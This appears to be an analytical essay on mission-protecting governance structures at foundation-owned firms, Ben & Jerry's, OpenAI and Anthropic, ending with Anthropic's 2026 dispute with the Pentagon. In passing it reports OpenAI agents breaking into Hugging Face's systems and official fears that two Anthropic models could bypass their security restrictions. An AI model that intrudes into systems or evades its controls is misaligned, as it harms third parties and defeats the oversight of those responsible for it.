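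Economists had reason to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly. Managers could become complacent, because nobody on the foundation's board has personal money at stake and no outsider can buy the company against the board's wishes. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a business school's summary of research on listed companies, also describes the opposite view, that long-term commitment, public trust and motivated employees make up for the missing profit incentive.

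The evidence favors the second view. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with companies under other kinds of ownership. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment. Earlier studies of profitability, growth and stock returns found that foundation-owned companies did about as well as conventional ones on average, or slightly better. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, concludes that the model is financially sustainable but needs good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

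These findings do not prove that foundations cause companies to last. A founder is more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company is already healthy, and low debt helps any company survive. Foundations that own companies also fund some of the research. For example, the Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project to build an international database that matches foundation-owned companies with comparable ones.

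The larger problem is that survival, debt and profit do not measure whether a company has kept to a public purpose. The nearest substitute is an ESG score, a rating of a company's environmental, social and governance practices. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, by a co-author of a study covering 28 countries, reports that foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than family-owned and investor-owned ones. But a brewer can earn a high score for saving water even if its controlling foundation exists to fund science. The score does not measure whether the company ever gave up profit for its own stated purpose.

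Researchers also disagree about how committed these companies are to a purpose beyond business. The IE University article describes charters that explicitly include social or environmental aims. Sasin writes that some foundations have no formal purpose for the company, and that the business purpose usually dominates in practice.

### Why Novo Nordisk and Hershey are easier cases

The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* why such companies can satisfy both investors and foundations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four objectives. One is to give the company a stable basis for its business and research, which the foundation achieves largely by keeping control. The other three are to support medical research, diabetes research at Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. All three need money, which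 the company's profits supply.

The American chocolate maker Hershey is similar. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes and uses its income from the company to support a school. The trustees would violate their duty to the school if they appointed directors who sacrificed profit to some other cause.

Suppose a foundation owns a quarter of a company, and a new product would add $100 million to the company's dividends. The foundation would receive another $25 million for research or schooling, so its mission gives it a reason to favor the product. The OpenAI Foundation would also have more to give away if OpenAI earned more. But if OpenAI's new product were a dangerous AI model, releasing it could cause the kind of harm the Foundation exists to prevent.

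The Danish and American cases do support the narrower claim that a legal structure can keep control with a self-appointed board for a very long time while public investors hold shares and earn good returns. They are much weaker evidence that those boards would put the mission ahead of profit, because the boards have rarely needed to. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia and the German engineering group Bosch also have structures that protect a mission, but neither has outside investors who might object.

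### What the Ben & Jerry's board could do

Ben & Jerry's had an owner that wanted profits. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and first sold shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. To complete the deal, Unilever agreed to share control with an independent board.

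The contracts divided power by subject:

- Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran finances and operations and to whom all the staff ultimately reported.
- The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand. It could block a license or other use of the trademark if a majority reasonably decided that this would damage the brand's essential integrity.
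- The board also oversaw the company's charitable giving.

Independent directors held nine of the eleven seats, and Unilever filled the other two. The independent directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one of the group.

For 20 years the two sides kept their disagreements private, though the independent directors considered suing Unilever at times. The board later said that in 2008 it had persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, because the closure would have devastated the local economy. If this is accurate, it is the best example of the lock overriding a business decision, but the account comes from a lawsuit the board filed.

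### The dispute over sales in Israel

Since the late 1980s, the businessman Avi Zinger had held a license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and in the territories it has controlled since 1967. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. Israeli law does not let a company refuse sales because of a customer's location, so Zinger could not stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel. A year later, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022.

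The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had a line added to the announcement against the board's wishes, saying that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position. The board was responsible for the brand but could not control what the company published on its own website.

Many American states have laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, and several sold their Unilever stock. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's market value of about $150 billion at the time. That value fell by almost $10 billion over a short period that July, but Unilever had also just released disappointing results. The dispute clearly hurt Unilever, but how much of the loss it caused is unknown.

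In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the Hebrew and Arabic rights to the Ben & Jerry's brand and letting him sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked. The Ben & Jerry's board sued, arguing that Unilever had no right to transfer them, and settled that December. Zinger kept his rights, and Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever later agreed to spend another $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or direct help for the farmers.

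The settlement led to another dispute, and in March 2024 an arbitrator decided that Unilever had reasonably refused the first groups Mittal chose. In November the board sued again, claiming that Unilever had unreasonably blocked donations and stopped the company from speaking about Israel on social media. Unilever denied the claims.

### How the board lost its members

In December 2025 Unilever finished moving its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board.

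The former directors are challenging these changes in court. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company had funded, joined the lawsuit after the funding stopped (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Magnum replied that the new rules followed the merger agreement and its standard practice.

On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed major parts of the case, but several claims about control and money can continue (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Days later, the company named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen argues the company added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments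 give it the governance that the merger agreement requires.

The founders of Ben & Jerry's have since explored a plan to separate the company from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum says Ben & Jerry's is not for sale, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération* of October 26.

Ben & Jerry's still campaigns. In Food Processing's *Ben & Jerry's Shows its New Social Activism* (2026), a spokesperson lists recent stands on voting rights, refugees and immigration enforcement, including criticism of the Trump administration. Cohen says Magnum is destroying the brand and that it has shied away from criticism when it matters most. Cohen and the spokesperson may both be partly right. The company can keep supporting causes that suit its owner, but the people who could insist on causes its owner dislikes are gone.

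### Did the board have too much power or too little?

Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Zinger began with a license that was due to expire and ended with permanent rights. Fried and Reiter blame a structure in which directors answered to nobody. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of these disputes.

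They also argue that the directors went beyond the mission. The governing documents listed priorities such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to genetically modified ingredients, and described the social mission as nonpartisan. But the mission statement also included the goal to "eliminate injustices" in local, national and international communities. A board could reasonably conclude from this that it was allowed to take a position on the dispute, while an owner could reasonably think the word "nonpartisan" ruled that out.

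The directors' independence allowed them to cause a crisis by starting a fight their owner did not want, but on this evidence they had too little power to win it. Unilever controlled the staff, the money and the company's public statements, and it transferred the Israeli business before any court decided whether the contracts allowed it. Later, Magnum changed the rules on who could serve on the board.

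### Fried's warning about OpenAI

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. They think the directors dismissed Sam Altman at least partly over safety. The dismissal put investors' money at risk, and Altman still ended up in charge. Several researchers whom Fried and Reiter consider especially concerned about safety, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to start competing companies. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new company a similar lock. The dismissal may have made OpenAI less safe, as Fried and Reiter suggest, but we can't observe what OpenAI would have done if the directors had kept Altman.

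Fried doesn't think OpenAI's restructuring solved this problem, although it gave the company's directors a duty to consider stockholders. He told Gioino that the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". Under the safety rule, directors can't consider profit at all. Fried and Reiter point out that even under the ordinary balancing duty, directors could give profit a weight of 20%, and the mission and the interests of people the company affects 40% each. The attorneys general don't protect investors either, because their job is to hold the Foundation to its mission.

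Fried and Reiter accept that the same freedom should worry people who want the mission to come first. They think OpenAI's present directors are more likely to do too little for the mission than too much, partly because most also govern the company and partly because rivals have caught up. If OpenAI stopped a dangerous project, its engineers could take the idea elsewhere, so the directors might give up a lot of money for little public benefit.

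Their greater worry is about later directors. Ben & Jerry's first independent directors had served quietly on its board before the sale, and nobody expected their successors to fight Unilever two decades later. The OpenAI Foundation's directors also choose their own successors. Fried advises designers to "imagine successors who are not as congenial". Successors can also be too congenial, since a board that always defers to managers can keep choosing new members who do the same.

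Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure because of its stockholder failsafe, although they acknowledge that the failsafe weakens the trustees. Their paper appeared in May 2026, before the founders received a special share that may have changed who can use the failsafe. They base their warning on only two failures, which are enough to identify a danger but not to estimate how often it will occur.

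### When health insurers stopped being charities

The conversion of American health insurers and hospitals into ordinary businesses is a closer precedent for OpenAI's recapitalization. Before each conversion, state officials had to decide how much of the organization's value belonged to charity.

Blue Cross of California, one of the best-known examples, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993 and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. It argued that it owed charity nothing because the parent was still a nonprofit. The state regulator at first accepted this, but changed its position after consumer groups objected. The dispute ended in 1996 with the creation of two health foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, which together received more than $3 billion in cash and stock. Because WellPoint's shares already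 traded publicly, officials could use the market price to help value the charity's stake, but there was no such price for OpenAI in 2025.

The foundations preserved the money for public use but not the insurer's nonprofit purpose. *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (Leemore Dafny, 2019) studied conversions by Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers in 11 states. It found that where the converting insurer had a large market share, both it and its rivals raised premiums afterward.

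Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals improved their profit margins more, but the researchers found no difference in death rates or in the share of patients who were poor. An organization that gives up its nonprofit form therefore does not always harm the people it was supposed to serve. The change seems more dangerous when the organization has market power, as the leading AI companies may.

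In OpenAI's conversion, the Foundation received a large block of stock, as the California foundations did. But it also kept control of the company, so it can still try to protect the original purpose directly.

### Which conditions do AI companies meet?

Novo Nordisk and Hershey, whose mission locks lasted, each had a controlling owner with no plan to sell and no need for quick returns. They also had purposes that outsiders could partly measure, such as funding a school or medical research. Most importantly, making a profit usually served those purposes. Both companies had independent controllers, but so did Ben & Jerry's, whose lock failed, so independence alone is not enough.

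| Condition | Novo Nordisk and Hershey | Ben & Jerry's under Unilever | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient capital | Yes | Only partly, because Unilever answered to its own investors | Partly: the Foundation can wait, but the company needs outside money | Partly: investors accept limited votes, but the company has huge computing bills |
| Controllers independent of managers | A self-appointing foundation or trust | Yes, but without control of staff | Mostly no, because most Foundation directors also govern the company | Yes for the trustees, no for the founders |
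| A purpose that outsiders can measure | Largely | In part, such as rules on ingredients | No | No |
| Profit usually serves the purpose | Yes | Sometimes | Often, but not when a profitable model is dangerous | Often, but not when a profitable model is dangerous |

AI companies could most easily improve on the third condition. Nobody can measure whether a company has benefited humanity, but outsiders can check whether it completed a promised safety test before releasing a model or stopped when the result crossed a published limit. Rules requiring such tests and limits would give future trustees less room to reinterpret the mission and let everyone else see when the trustees had failed to protect it. The mission would still conflict with profit, so controllers would need enough power to enforce a limit even when doing so was expensive.

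## Does private trusteeship replace democratic accountability?

Controllers who could enforce a safety limit regardless of the consequences would make a mission lock stronger, but this would also give a few private people more power over a technology that affects everyone. Under such private trusteeship, the people who control a matter of public concern must act for the public, but the public can neither choose nor remove them. As critics argue, this cannot replace democratic accountability, which is the public's ability to demand reasons from decision-makers, sanction them and replace them. But ordinary companies are no more democratic, and elected governments can abuse their power too. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 over military uses of Claude is a hard case for both critics and defenders of private trusteeship.

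### The argument in steps

Several writers supply parts of the democratic argument. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Decisions about advanced AI have large effects on people everywhere, and those people cannot opt out.
2. Anyone who makes such decisions should answer to the people who must live with them.
3. Founders or sitting trustees choose the trustees of AI companies, and the public cannot remove them.
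4. The trustees' power is therefore illegitimate, even if they mean well and decide well.

Power is legitimate when the people who hold it have a right to decide for others. If an engineer took over a town's water supply and provided cleaner water than the council had, residents could still object that nobody had put the engineer in charge.

The claim that people cannot opt out is strongest for decisions about safety. Hugging Face had not agreed to anything when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and criminals can use an AI product to attack a hospital that has never bought one. The claim is weaker for decisions about a chatbot's tone or price, since users who dislike them can switch to a rival.

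The duty to answer to those affected also needs a limit. A carmaker's choice of brakes affects every pedestrian, but pedestrians do not elect its board. Instead, legislatures set safety standards, regulators enforce them and injured people can sue. So the argument requires that the public be able to limit what AI companies' directors do, through institutions it controls, but not that it elect those directors.

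The claim about removal fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Two elected attorneys general can take the OpenAI Foundation's directors to court, but no elected official has similar authority over Anthropic's trustees.

### Legitimacy and effectiveness

Critics often combine this argument about who has the right to decide with the claim that mission locks fail to restrain profit. Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, mainly argues that the locks fail. She observes that the leading companies all consider AI's effects on society "too important to be left to purely corporate incentives". But her conclusion that companies put profit first under every legal form is about results, not about who has the right to decide.

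Others make similar claims about effectiveness. In an article for The Fletcher School, Alnoor Ebrahim reads changes in OpenAI's mission statement as a sign that the company now ranks profit above safety. The Harvard Law Review's editors predict in *Artificial Intelligence* that corporate governance tools will keep failing to prevent "amoral drift" at OpenAI and Anthropic. They suspect that the greatest threat to the companies' missions comes from surrounding groups in the technology industry rather than from traditional stockholders.

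Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman, argued from experience in a 2024 essay for The Economist that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit and that governments need to regulate them. Their view deserves some weight because they had held the trustees' power themselves. Toner has since worked more directly with policymakers, and in September 2025 she was the new interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025). The AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury had drawn the same lesson from Altman's return a few weeks after it happened, writing in *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that OpenAI's new board looked like any other startup's and that companies "can't police themselves".

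The democratic objection to private trusteeship could hold even if the trustees did their job well. Suppose Anthropic's trustees kept the company from releasing any profitable but dangerous model for ten years. The lock would have worked perfectly, but the public would still have had no say in which dangers counted, how much delay was worth accepting, or who sat on the trust. Conversely, an elected government could set up a democratically legitimate AI regulator and then let the industry dominate it.

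The distinction matters because a reform can help with one problem and worsen the other. If the main problem is that profit takes priority over the mission, Anthropic's stockholders should lose any power to override the trustees. But that change alone would make the trustees accountable to even fewer people.

Accountability to investors also differs from democratic accountability. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) makes clear that Fried and Reiter worry about directors who override stockholders, though their phrase for the people in charge of these missions, "self-appointed mission guardians", sounds like the democratic complaint. The stockholder failsafe they favor at Anthropic makes trustees more accountable to shareholders, in proportion to their holdings, but not to anyone else.

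### Private wealth and public power

The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich made a version of the democratic argument about philanthropy before Anthropic existed. In *Just Giving* (2018), he argues that a large foundation turns private wealth into public influence, with help from the tax system. Such a foundation has no customers who can go elsewhere and no voters who can remove its board, so neither of the usual ways of holding powerful organizations to account applies to it.

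Reich would keep foundations because he thinks they can justify their role in a democracy by experimenting. A foundation can pay for risky, long-term projects that companies and elected officials neglect, and the public can later adopt the ones that work.

This defense applies much better to the OpenAI Foundation's grants than to its control of OpenAI Group. If the Foundation pays for a new way to detect disease outbreaks, health departments can study the results and decide whether to use it. If the Foundation's safety committee lets OpenAI release a dangerous model, nobody can opt out of the consequences. The same nine or ten people may therefore have a reasonable claim to give money away as they see fit but a much weaker claim to judge risks for everyone.

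### Repair or replace?

Critics disagree about how to remedy the problem, and some want to improve the structures. Marquis, who accuses AI companies of "ethics-washing", still calls corporate governance "a less-discussed tool for accountability". He wants state governments, investors and the public to use it, partly because he thinks the Trump administration's AI plan has ended hopes of stronger federal oversight. Fan and Nguyen, who compare the corporate structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, also propose improvements. Lévesque examines legal means of enforcing the companies' missions.

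Two campaigns opposed OpenAI's restructuring plan in April 2025 but sought different remedies. Not For Private Gain wanted the nonprofit to keep control, and prominent AI researchers and at least three Nobel laureates supported its letter (Weiss, 2026, Arizona State Law Journal). A coalition of nonprofits and labor leaders wanted to give the nonprofit's assets to other charities. Either remedy would have left control or the assets with boards that the public does not elect.

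Other critics put little hope in better trustees. In *Big Tech's big lie*, the human rights advocates De Brún and Satija call public benefit status a "mirage of altruism" that helps companies avoid regulation and grab power. The AI Now Institute, which later published Lévesque's report, treats the concentration of power in large technology companies as the central problem with AI in *Artificial Power*. If that is right, giving a trustee a better mission would still leave the company too powerful.

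Reforming private trusteeship is compatible in principle with public regulation, because a legislature can regulate companies that have trustees. The two conflict only if having trustees makes regulation less likely. Reform could bring more independent directors, clearer limits and published reasons for decisions, all of which would help, but the public still could not choose or remove the people in charge unless someone outside the company gained a say in that choice.

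### "Every company is privately governed"

Defenders of mission locks can reply that critics compare these structures with an ideal democracy, when the likely alternative is an ordinary company. Only stockholders elect the directors of Alphabet and Meta, and those directors owe the public no special duty. If Anthropic dissolved its trust, the trustees' votes would go to founders and investors. On this argument, it is better to have trustees who must consider humanity than to leave control to directors with no such obligation.

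The objection that trustees lack democratic accountability gives no reason to prefer an ordinary company to one with a mission lock. This shows that the trustees' power is no less legitimate than the power of other corporate boards, but not that it is legitimate. A duty to the public is also weaker when no public official has clear authority to enforce it, as is the case at Anthropic.

A stronger version of the reply is that trustees for humanity can at least take foreigners' interests into account. OpenAI and Anthropic both claim to serve humanity, but an American regulator would answer to American voters. Even perfect democratic control in Washington would leave the roughly 96% of humanity who aren't American without a vote.

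People outside the United States cannot vote for the officials who would regulate American AI companies. This is a real weakness in the critics' position, but it supports international agreements at least as much as it supports trustees. People in Kenya or Brazil have no more say over Anthropic's trustees than over the US Senate. Their governments can bargain with the United States or restrict an AI company's business in their countries, but they have no seat on the trust.

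### Courts and central banks

Democracies keep some decisions away from voters because judges sometimes have to protect unpopular people, and central bankers to raise interest rates before an election, when politicians would prefer not to. If voters accept a central bank's independence from them because short-term pressure leads to bad decisions, they might accept the same independence for an AI company's trustees, who face similar pressure from investors.

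Ben Bernanke, now a trustee at Anthropic, chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. A president nominated him and the Senate confirmed him for each term, the second time by 70 votes to 30. Congress had set the Fed's goals in law, and he had to explain the Fed's decisions to congressional committees twice a year. No public body had a part in making him a trustee, and a legislature or court can summon him to explain his work as one only by using its general powers to demand testimony.

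| | Federal Reserve governors | Federal judges | OpenAI Foundation directors | Anthropic trustees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the mandate? | Congress | The Constitution's authors and Congress | OpenAI's founders, with later terms from two attorneys general | Anthropic |
| Who appoints them? | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, with the Senate's consent | The sitting directors | The sitting trustees, after consulting the company |
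| What reasons do they give the public? | Minutes of interest rate meetings and regular testimony | Written opinions in important cases | A required yearly report on the mission | A short commentary in Anthropic's yearly report |
| Who can remove them? | The president, for cause, or Congress by impeachment | Congress, by impeachment | Fellow directors, or a court | Fellow trustees |
| Can elected officials change the mandate? | Yes, by statute | Yes, by statute or constitutional amendment | Only indirectly, through general laws or the courts | Only indirectly, through general laws |

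The comparison with public bodies therefore fails on the most important point. Elected representatives make a central bank independent, define its job and can revoke its independence, whereas no elected official decided that Anthropic's trustees should be independent.

Public bodies fit the table's categories less neatly than it suggests. Five of the twelve votes on American interest rates belong to presidents of regional reserve banks, whom those banks' directors choose with the approval of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors. Judges are removed so rarely that the possibility seldom influences their decisions. Still, a statute or a constitution establishes each of these arrangements.

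The mission's vagueness widens the accountability gap. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should hand power to independent officials only when they can set a clear goal and monitor progress toward it. He thinks elected politicians should keep the large choices about values. The goal of stable prices comes close to meeting his test, but developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit does not, because people disagree about what counts as a benefit and how much risk it justifies.

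Trustees could still copy some of the practices that make insulated public bodies tolerable. They could publish their reasons when they replace a director, or report each year what they asked the company to do and whether it did so. They could also give an outside public body the right to nominate one trustee. A company can adopt these measures on its own, but they would not give the trustees a public mandate, which only a legislature can grant.

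### Founders who say they should not decide alone

The founders accept part of the critics' argument. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Altman. Amodei answered that no one had. He said he was uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he supported regulation. Altman made a similar point in his principles of April 2026.

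Founders can hold this view and keep their jobs without hypocrisy. No single company can create a regulator, and if a company gave up its power before a public body existed to assume that power, less careful competitors might gain the most.

Founders can share power inside their own companies whenever they like. A year after Amodei's CBS interview, he and his co-founders instead took a voting majority at Anthropic. They could have set an expiry date on that majority, or arranged for some of the votes to pass to a public body once one existed. Either would still have protected the mission from investors, and would have matched what Amodei told CBS. He conceded in the interview that people in his position should answer to the public, but his statement gave the public no means of making them do so.

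### Slow, captured or abusive governments

Some defenders of private trusteeship doubt that governments can control AI. In *The AI power paradox*, Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, warn that AI is so complex and advances so fast that governments will find it "almost impossible" to make relevant rules in time. They still want governments to catch up, and they describe AI companies as holding the kind of power that once belonged only to states.

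Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* takes a harder line, calling the claim that AI is too complex to govern "a shoddy defense of the broken incentive structure producing it". Recent experience partly supports both sides. According to Just Security, only California and New York among American jurisdictions have enforceable duties for developers of the most advanced models, and neither lets regulators halt a release. Yet the federal government moved quickly when it already had the legal power. In June 2026 it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared they could bypass their security restrictions. It lifted the limits a few weeks later, after agreeing on guardrails with the company, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

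If governments are merely slow to regulate AI, trustees can justify their power as a stopgap, which implies that it should shrink as governments pass laws. This justification is weaker if companies have captured the government, because companies that lobby against rules cannot fairly cite the lack of rules as a reason to trust their own trustees.

The most serious possibility is that an elected government abuses AI to watch its citizens, silence its critics or help its leaders stay in office after losing an election. Someone outside the government then needs to be able to refuse, and the companies that make the technology are well placed to do so. Anthropic believed it faced a government demand of this kind in 2026.

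### What Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its public one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the use of weapons that kill without human control.

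In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, which existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

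On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to the military and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

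Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the requested access. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Hegseth forbade defense contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and formally made the supply chain designation on March 3. The government had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

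### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. They had opposite results.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | March 26: Lin blocks the government's actions | April 8: the judges refuse to suspend the designation |
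| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Lin's ruling had struck it down | In force, with Anthropic asking the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism protected by the First Amendment. She also found that the government had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and that the designation exceeded Hegseth's authority. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that each of these grounds would have been enough by itself. Anthropic lost its claim that the government had violated the separation of powers. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not impose "sweeping penalties" on a critic.

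The appeals court in Washington had signaled early that it would defer more to the Pentagon. When the judges refused to suspend the designation, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military purchasing during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

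The judges saw different risks in the same product. Lin emphasized that the two limits were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and that the company could not access Claude after the military installed it. The majority in Washington emphasized that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in training, before delivery. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a buyer who trusts a supplier's contract may still worry about what the supplier has built into the product.

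Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Its lawyers argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

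The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, contractors may not use Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work, but other federal agencies may use them.

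### The case that Anthropic overrode elected representatives

The Pentagon held that a private company cannot set policy for the US government (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *US judge rules Trump administration's blacklisting of Anthropic illegal*). Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces. Congress writes the laws on surveillance and weapons, and courts interpret them. A contract that permits all lawful uses lets these institutions set the limits. Anthropic wanted to add its own limits, and voters cannot remove Amodei if he sets them badly.

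In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a narrower argument that is harder to answer. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier of essential technology that sells its product and then "reserves control over lawful military uses", because commanders need to know before a crisis what their tools will do.

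Suppose an AI developer let the Justice Department use its model, but not for voting rights cases, because its founders thought voting rights law was unjust. Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would call that an abuse of private power. If they object only because they dislike the cause, they are defending a policy without explaining why a company should decide it.

### The case that Anthropic defended the public

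Anthropic's supporters can answer that democracy involves more than electing a president. Citizens also have rights against the officials they elect, and mass surveillance can weaken the free debate that elections depend on. Hegseth's demand came from a January 9 department memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts. Congress had passed no law requiring Anthropic to permit either use it had refused, so the company rejected a buyer's terms without breaking the law.

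*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), from the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT, asked the Washington appeals court for permission to file a brief supporting immediate relief for Anthropic. Techdirt's *Pete Hegseth And His Department Of Unconstitutional Revenge Lose Again In California* (2026) portrayed Anthropic as more principled than the government in the dispute.

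Anthropic's refusal also made the question public and helped start a debate that the company had no authority to decide. Without the refusal, the Pentagon and its suppliers could have settled the terms in contracts that few people would read. In her first ruling, which the post *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces, Lin wrote that the case "touches on an important public debate".

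### When is a private refusal a veto?

How far Anthropic overrode the government depends on how easily the government could replace Anthropic's model. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from. If so, Anthropic's refusal did not reduce his authority, because he could do everything he wanted with another company's model. But he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon kept negotiating even after it punished the company. If only one company could supply a model the military needed to stop attacks on power stations, that company's usage policy would constrain the military much as a law would, without Congress having passed one. The same would be true if every leading developer adopted the same limits.

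How a company refuses also matters. Anthropic said in advance which two uses it would refuse, gave reasons and offered to help the customer leave. That is close to the public reasoning we expect from judges and regulators, and much easier to accept than a hidden change to a model or a refusal in the middle of an operation. On these facts, Anthropic had a strong claim to refuse, but no claim to decide whether the United States would use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it did not assert one in its February 26 statement.

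Anthropic's mission is to benefit humanity, but its surveillance limit protected only Americans, and its military policy allowed work on foreign intelligence. There may be good practical reasons for this, since American law makes a similar distinction. But it weakens the suggestion that trustees for humanity will represent the people whom American voters overlook.

On effectiveness, the dispute counts against the view that AI companies always put money first. Even at its full two-year value, the Pentagon agreement was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. But the ban on business with defense contractors was a far greater threat, and Hegseth had warned of it before Amodei refused.

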